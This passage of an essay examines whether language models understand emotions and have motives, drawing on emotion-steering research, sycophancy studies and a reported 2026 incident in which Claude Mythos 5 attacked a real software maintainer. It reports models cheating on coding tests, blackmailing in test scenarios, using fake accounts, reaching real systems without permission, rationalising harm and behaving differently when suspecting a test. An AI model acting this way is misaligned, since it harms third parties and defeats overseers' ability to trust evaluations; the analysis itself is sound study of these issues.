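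It is unclear whose fear this would be. *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, a summary by Luo Lab, a neuroscience laboratory at Stanford, reports that when a text contained several characters with different emotions, the model represented each character's emotion separately. While Claude writes a story, the patterns follow the characters' feelings, and afterwards they may return to whatever fits Claude's own part in the conversation. When a user wrote that everything was terrible, the "loving" pattern became active before and during Claude's sympathetic reply. That pattern fits the reply better than it fits the user, who presumably wasn't feeling loving.

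The researchers then tested whether the patterns affect the model's preferences. They drew up 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping someone cheat elderly people out of their savings, and repeatedly asked the model which of two it would prefer. It tended to choose the one that more strongly activated patterns for pleasant emotions. This correlation doesn't show that the patterns caused the choices, since both could come from training that taught the model to approve of honest work. So the researchers steered the model with an emotion pattern while it was reading one of the options. Patterns for pleasant emotions made it more likely to prefer that option. The patterns therefore influence what the model says it prefers, though stating a preference between two imaginary tasks doesn't show that the model wants anything.

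Steering also changed the model's behavior. In one test, it had to write a program that met an impossibly strict time limit. The "desperate" pattern grew stronger after each failed attempt, peaked as the model considered a cheat, and fell once the cheat passed the tests. Adding the pattern made the model cheat more often, and adding "calm" made it cheat less. Even with the "desperate" pattern added, the model's written reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical while it cheated. In those cases a reader could not have detected the pattern from the tone, which is another reason not to rely on warm or anxious wording as evidence.

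Stronger emotion didn't always produce more of the same behaviour. In a test where the model could blackmail a manager over an affair, moderate anger made blackmail more common. Strong anger led it to tell the entire company about the affair, giving up its leverage as angry people sometimes do.

### Functional emotions

Anthropic says that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on human emotions and driven by representations of emotion concepts. It adds that this does not establish whether Claude feels anything. The representations are mostly local, reflecting whichever emotion is relevant to the text that Claude is reading or about to write. The researchers did not find that they keep a lasting record of how Claude feels, whereas a person saddened by bad news usually stays sad for hours, even while reading something cheerful.

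The emotion patterns mostly come from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, because anger and guilt affect what people write next. Post-training then changed how readily each pattern became active. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it made "gloomy" and "reflective" more active and "enthusiastic" less active.

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that the term "functional emotions" claims too much. Their objection is based on what emotions do, not on models' lack of a body or conscious feeling. In their view, emotions mainly serve to interpret a situation in light of what matters to someone and to reorganise how that person thinks and acts. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares someone to flee, and these changes last for a while.

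They give Claude partial credit for interpretation. But they note that brain research has not found a fixed signature for each emotion, so a consistent "fear" pattern looks to them more like knowledge of what the word means than a state of fear. Their suspicion is reasonable, though the consistency may come partly from the method. The researchers obtained each pattern by looking for what many stories had in common, which was bound to produce one pattern per emotion. The model's activity could still vary a good deal from one frightening conversation to another.

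Goldenberg and Gross's argument about reorganisation is stronger. They say that Claude's emotion patterns affect its output in the same way as any other information in the text, without narrowing attention, speeding anything up or producing a lasting shift. They are right that the evidence doesn't show such changes, but it is less clear that the changes don't occur. A model's attention heads respond to what is in the text, and researchers could check whether steering with the "afraid" pattern makes the model attend more to threats, or whether steering with "desperate" makes it consider fewer options before acting. Goldenberg and Gross ask for roughly this kind of evidence, and say they would accept that a language model has emotions if researchers found it.

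Results from much simpler models are also a reason for caution. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that emotion steering worked in the expected direction in all nine models tested. One was GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and struggles to keep a story consistent for a page. Five of the nine were base models, which confirms that a model doesn't need assistant training to have such patterns. If GPT-2 has a pattern for "desperate" that steers its output, then having that pattern doesn't show that a model understands much about desperate people. The Tylenol result is more impressive because the model had to work out that there was something to fear.

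### Mimicry with something behind it

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that findings like these make it increasingly hard to see language models as mere imitators. They have in mind imitation that relies on counts of which words follow which, or on something like Ned Block's enormous table of stored conversations. The evidence against this kind of imitation is strong, because a table of stored replies has no "drink 1" that someone could move from one story to another to get "beer".

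They also set out what a pattern must do to count as a representation. Their main example is a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge and to descriptions of it in many languages. Only that bridge produces its strongest responses. But these responses show only that the pattern correlates with the bridge. To count as a representation, the pattern must also help cause what the model says about the bridge and help explain why the model gets things right. When researchers raised the pattern's activity to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its own physical form, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

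By this test, the belief labels do better than the emotion vectors, because they explain how the model arrives at correct answers about Carla. The "afraid" pattern changes with the dose, and steering with other emotion patterns changes behaviour, but nobody has shown that the model needs the "afraid" pattern to give good advice about an overdose. A natural next experiment would be to switch that pattern off and see whether the advice gets worse.

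Beckmann and Queloz expect real representations to exist alongside memorised phrases and crude rules of thumb, sometimes in the same answer. A model could look up Carla's belief properly and still be misled by the label on a see-through bag, so finding a sophisticated mechanism in one task doesn't guarantee that the model uses one in the next.

Whether this evidence refutes the charge of mimicry depends on what the model is supposed to lack. A mimic lacks whatever normally produces the behaviour. People normally get Carla's belief right by keeping what she knows separate from what they themselves know. Some models demonstrably do something that serves the same purpose, though only in very simple stories. Anyone who thinks understanding requires the right internal process, but not necessarily a human one, should count this as evidence that these models understand.

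People normally show fear or love because they are afraid or love someone. For these emotions, the findings mostly describe how good mimicry works. Anthropic itself compares the model to a method actor, who gets inside a character's head to play the part well. An actor playing a widow needs a detailed idea of grief, and that idea shapes how she speaks and moves. Her performance depends on understanding grief, but it isn't evidence that her husband has died. Similarly, a model's use of emotion concepts is better evidence that it can read feelings than that it has them.

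The comparison with an actor fails when a model's output can affect real people. An actor who plays a murderer stops when the play ends, because she has a life of her own and reasons not to hurt anybody. Goldenberg and Gross report that in an unreleased version of Claude, steering towards desperation raised the rate of blackmail in the test from 22% to 72%, and steering the other way reduced it to zero. The manager and his affair were invented, but if a model connected to a real email account sent such a message, the threat would be just as real to the person who received it, whether or not anything in the model was desperate.

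---

This note is for the editor and is not part of the section. I did not use S9, the full emotion paper. The researcher noted that a tool had marked it "not to be used" and left the decision to you, and I saw no decision. I described the study from Anthropic's summary (S12), Luo Lab (S13) and Goldenberg and Gross (S4) instead. This leaves out four items from your brief: the 0.11 correlation, the +212 and −303 Elo figures, the separate patterns for the present speaker and the other speaker, and the user who says they feel great after the overdose. I also made the point about word statistics as a general remark, not as a limit stated in the paper. If you clear S9, the missing items belong under "Emotion patterns in Claude".

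## Whether models have motives of their own

The argument from missing motives depends on the premise that language models don't want anything. Most people who make it find this premise obvious, but models often behave as though they want to be liked, to please the person they are talking to, or to finish a job. Whether that counts as having motives depends partly on what a motive is.

### What would count as a motive

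On a minimal definition, a motive is a stable tendency to bring about some outcome in different situations and by different means. Motives in this sense come in degrees. Tom wants Maya to think well of him, so he will phone if a message doesn't work, and come home early if she doesn't pick up. A thermostat also tends to bring about an outcome, a set room temperature, but only by switching the boiler on and off. A chess program can find new ways to win, but only at chess.

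Many people would say this leaves out the most important part, the feeling of wanting something. Helton, who thinks desire probably requires pleasures and pains, would ask whether a model ever feels a need. Jaeger would ask whether it has a stake in its own survival, because he claims that only something that has to keep itself going can have goals of its own. His claim allows for motives that don't help their owner survive, since parents sometimes die for their children.

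A model's behaviour is good evidence that it has motives only if a motive is just a tendency to pursue an outcome. A model could pursue an outcome relentlessly without feeling anything or having to obtain its own energy. But this kind of motive is also the one that matters most for reproducing what people do, because people react to how others act on their wishes. If a motive requires feelings or a metabolism, critics are probably right that models have none, but a system may not need either to predict or imitate a person.

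### Likeable answers to personality tests

People tend to make themselves sound better than they are on questionnaires because they want others to like and respect them. Psychologists call this social desirability bias. In 2024, Aadesh Salecha, Johannes Eichstaedt and colleagues found a similar bias in language models, which Salecha and Eichstaedt explain in Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025). They gave models a 100-question personality test. Sometimes they wiped the model's memory after each question, sometimes after every 20, and sometimes they asked all 100 together.

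After about five questions in a row, the models began to describe themselves as more outgoing, agreeable and conscientious, and as less neurotic. Salecha compares this shift to an average person suddenly being in the 90th percentile for extroversion. Models that were told at the start that they were taking a personality test showed the shift from the first question, so they were probably responding to the kind of test and not just to its length.

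Shuffling or rewording the questions made no difference. Reversing them, so that a high score became the undesirable answer, reduced the shift only a little. A habit of agreeing regardless of the question may therefore explain a small part of the effect, but not most of it.

In a person, this would be fairly good evidence of a wish to be liked. Eichstaedt's explanation is that models learned the behavior from people in their training text, and that training on people's ratings then reinforced it. He notes that nobody trained the models to answer personality tests this way. The tendency carried over to a new situation, as a motive would. But models give up nothing by describing themselves as agreeable, and the evidence would be more convincing if they gave something up to be liked. Eichstaedt suggests testing them with economic games, such as ones in which a player decides how much money to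 share, which would come closer to showing whether they do.

### Truth, kindness and appearances

People's motives often conflict, and how someone settles the conflict shows how much each motive matters. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, measured this with a formula that psychologists had developed to explain why people are polite. Suppose that a friend has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five, and asks how it tasted. The formula gives each possible remark a total:

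total = w₁ × truth + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × self-presentation

Truth is the logarithm of the probability that the friend will work out the speaker's real opinion. Kindness is the number of stars that the friend will, on average, think the speaker would give. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ show how much the speaker cares about each aim, and the speaker is more likely to choose a remark with a higher total. Here is how three remarks compare with invented numbers, leaving out self-presentation:

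| Remark | Truth | Kindness | Total if truth counts 0.7 and kindness 0.3 | Total if 0.45 and 0.55 | Total if 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | −0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| "Not amazing" | −1.6 | 2.8 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| "Amazing" | −4.6 | 4.8 | −1.8 | 0.6 | 2.9 |

Someone who cares mostly about truth will probably say "terrible", and someone who cares mostly about kindness will say "amazing". They will choose "not amazing" only when the two aims are nearly balanced. In the original study, people who had to be both honest and kind often chose this sort of remark.

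Self-presentation is about what the friend will think of the speaker. The number φ describes the impression the speaker wants to give, from 0 (caring only about kindness) to 1 (caring only about truth). The φ that best fitted people was 0.49 when they were told to be informative, 0.37 when they were told to be kind, and 0.36 when they were told to be both.

Murthy and colleagues gave similar situations to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini. When not told which aim to favour, the models leaned towards truth, and a little reasoning before answering raised φ by about 0.2. This is evidence against the idea that these models are driven mainly by a wish to please.

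However, an instruction to make the friend feel good changed the models far more than it changed people. The models' φ dropped sharply and the weight on self-presentation rose, while the weights on truth and kindness were both low. This pattern describes a speaker who wants to seem kind but cares much less about whether the friend ends up thinking well of the cake. Murthy and colleagues had predicted this pattern for flattery. *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy and Qian, 2025) concludes that a simple prompt can easily get models to give up some values in favour of others.

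A preference that one sentence can overturn isn't very stable. These models may have had a stable tendency to follow instructions but no settled preference between truth and kindness. The fitted weights are also rough. The formula's predictions had an average squared error of 0.03 with the fitted weights and 0.06 with random ones. And one of the three versions of the question asked what somebody else would say, which tests a model's expectations of people at least as much as its own preferences.

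The researchers then followed two small open models, Qwen and Llama, through further training on ratings of replies. One set of ratings rewarded truthfulness and following instructions, and training on it made both models put more weight on truth. The other set emphasised helpfulness and harmlessness, and made them put more weight on kindness. Most of the change came in the first quarter of this training. Qwen put more weight on truth than Llama did with either set of ratings, and the researchers suspect that pretraining is responsible. But both models had already been through their developers' instruction tuning, which could also explain the difference.

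### Flattery as a habit

Suppose Tom shows a model a draft apology to Maya that is mostly about how badly he needs a break, and the model tells him it is heartfelt. Researchers call such flattery sycophancy, and it could come from a motive to please. Byrnes counts approval among the main human social drives, and developers have rewarded models for winning approval.

It could also be a habit. A customer who answers a waiter's "Enjoy your meal" with "You too" says it because it is usually the right reply, not because he hopes the waiter will enjoy the meal. A motive to please should adapt better than this. A model that wanted Tom to be pleased would take into account that he will be much less pleased once Maya has read the apology. It would also stop praising users who obviously disliked praise, whereas a model with only the habit would go on saying "heartfelt".

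The evidence so far fits a habit slightly better than a motive. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* mentions an April 2026 paper which found that the way users phrase their messages affects how much models flatter them. We would expect this result if certain wordings set off a learned response. But people also adjust their honesty to how they are asked, so the finding doesn't rule out a motive.

Rewards produced the flattery, but that doesn't settle whether the model has a motive, because in Byrnes's account rewards also produce people's desires. A motive differs from a habit in how flexibly it works. Steering Claude's emotion patterns changed which tasks it said it preferred, but the model didn't have to give anything up to state a preference.

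### The attack on a software maintainer

A better test would put a real person's interests in the way of something the model was trying to do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, produced such a case by accident in July 2026. It gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge, which was to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

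In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) calls this serious, although it caused no real-world harm. Anthropic called it "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

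Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. It may have believed they were fictional, in which case the attack would be weak evidence about its concern for others. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the run from just before the model submitted the code. The replays took place in a simulation with no internet connection.

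Models on long tasks work from a summary of what they have done so far. The researchers removed misleading words such as "persona" from this summary and added up to 16 pieces of information that stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model carry on or asked it directly whether continuing would harm a real person and whether it was outside the task.

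With about four pieces of extra information, Mythos 5 more often than not described the attack as harmful and outside the task. With all 16, it still continued in every replay, and the extra information made no difference to how often it did so. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing, so some replays did not go as far as the original run.

A direct prohibition worked much better. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 replays. An order usually made the model change course, whereas knowing that someone would be hurt did not.

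Five of the six other models in the main comparison showed the same gap between what they said and what they did, though less strongly. The gap also depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all Claude models, showed a clear gap.

### Excuses

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 12%, it treated the 2026 date as a sign that the environment was artificial, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026.

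Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning that favours whichever conclusion would let the model continue its task. They note that every bad argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the maintainer was real and bad arguments would tend to favour the wrong answer even if nothing was pushing the model towards it. Mythos 5 also made such arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, which is stronger evidence because it suggests that a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The model also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, despite having no new evidence.

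The researchers think that the motive, if it is one, is to complete whatever task the model has. On the undemanding definition, this is a better candidate than the wish to be liked. In a larger set of simulated challenges, when Mythos 5 gave up on an attack, the main reason in its written reasoning was a practical obstacle. A system that looks for another route when one is blocked, and gives up only when it runs out of routes, has much of what a motive needs. But this would be an odd motive by human standards, because someone else sets the task each time. A person who would pursue any task with equal determination, and had no wishes between tasks, would seem to lack an inner life.

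### Understanding without being moved

Plato's Socrates argued that nobody knowingly does wrong, so anyone who does wrong must have misjudged what is good. Some modern philosophers hold the milder view that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong must feel at least some pull against doing it. They think someone who calls an act wrong but feels no such pull is only repeating what other people call wrong. Others think a clever and heartless person could understand morality perfectly and not care, and the swindler who reads a widow's grief seems to be such a person.

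Mythos 5 looks rather like the swindler. It could generate a statement that a real person would be harmed, but this didn't affect what it did. Philosophers on the other side could reply that the model was only producing the words people use about such acts. Critics of language models make a similar argument about understanding in general.

But the excuses don't fit the comparison well, because a heartless swindler has no need to persuade himself that the widow is imaginary. People who rationalise like this usually feel the force of the judgement they are trying to escape. The researchers suggest that the model could do it without a conscience, because training may have favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion helps to complete the task, whether or not the evidence supports it.

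It is also possible that the model never applied what it knew, like the models that knew Mary was unaware of the mould but mispredicted what she would do. A correct answer about harm shows that the model can use this knowledge when asked, but doesn't show that the knowledge affects what it does during a task. Across the models tested, between 11% and 57% of the runs that continued the attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A person can be thoughtless in this way too, and be horrified when somebody points it out. The 16 additions did point out the facts, but they didn't prompt the model to think about what followed from them.

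### Why newer models attacked less

The argument from missing motives predicts that models will know what matters to people without being moved by it, and Mythos 5 did roughly that. But the argument applies to every language model, and Järviniemi and colleagues found enormous differences between them. They ran eight models through 100 simulated challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider:

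| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Neither Mythos 5 nor Mythos 5.1 has a body or had a childhood, so if missing drives were enough to explain the attacks, both models should have attacked. When Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 held back, their main stated reason was that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. This suggests training can make a model act on such considerations, regardless of what it feels, if anything.

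But the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether the later models have improved or just become better at recognising such tests. Anthropic and the institute disagree about this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The suspicion has continued to grow. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its audits, judged that the suspicion had shaped a choice in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5 and 43% for the later Mythos 5.2. It complains that Anthropic hasn't said how much this changes the model's behaviour.

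A person who behaves well only when someone is watching has a social motive. The models that gave likeable answers to personality tests behaved similarly, since their answers changed once they detected what kind of test they were taking. This could be something like a concern for reputation, or a learned response to things that look like tests. To tell which, researchers would need a situation in which behaving well conflicted with what a tester would reward, and the model could detect the conflict.

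The incident is weak evidence about models in general. It happened in a hacking exercise, where models are meant to attack systems, and The Record reports that the institute says its own choices "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. Most of the 43 runs involved no such actions. The researchers also relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drove their behaviour. But the incident was not isolated, since Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four others in which Claude models got into real systems without permission. The behaviour in those cases was more excusable because the models had been wrongly told that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

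A model that is indifferent to one stranger may still have social motives, just as a person might, and it may still understand people well. Fake accounts put pressure on a maintainer only because people find it harder to refuse several people than one. Mythos 5 may have picked up the tactic from reports of earlier attacks without working out why it succeeds, but in using it, the model treated the maintainer as someone who cares what other people think.
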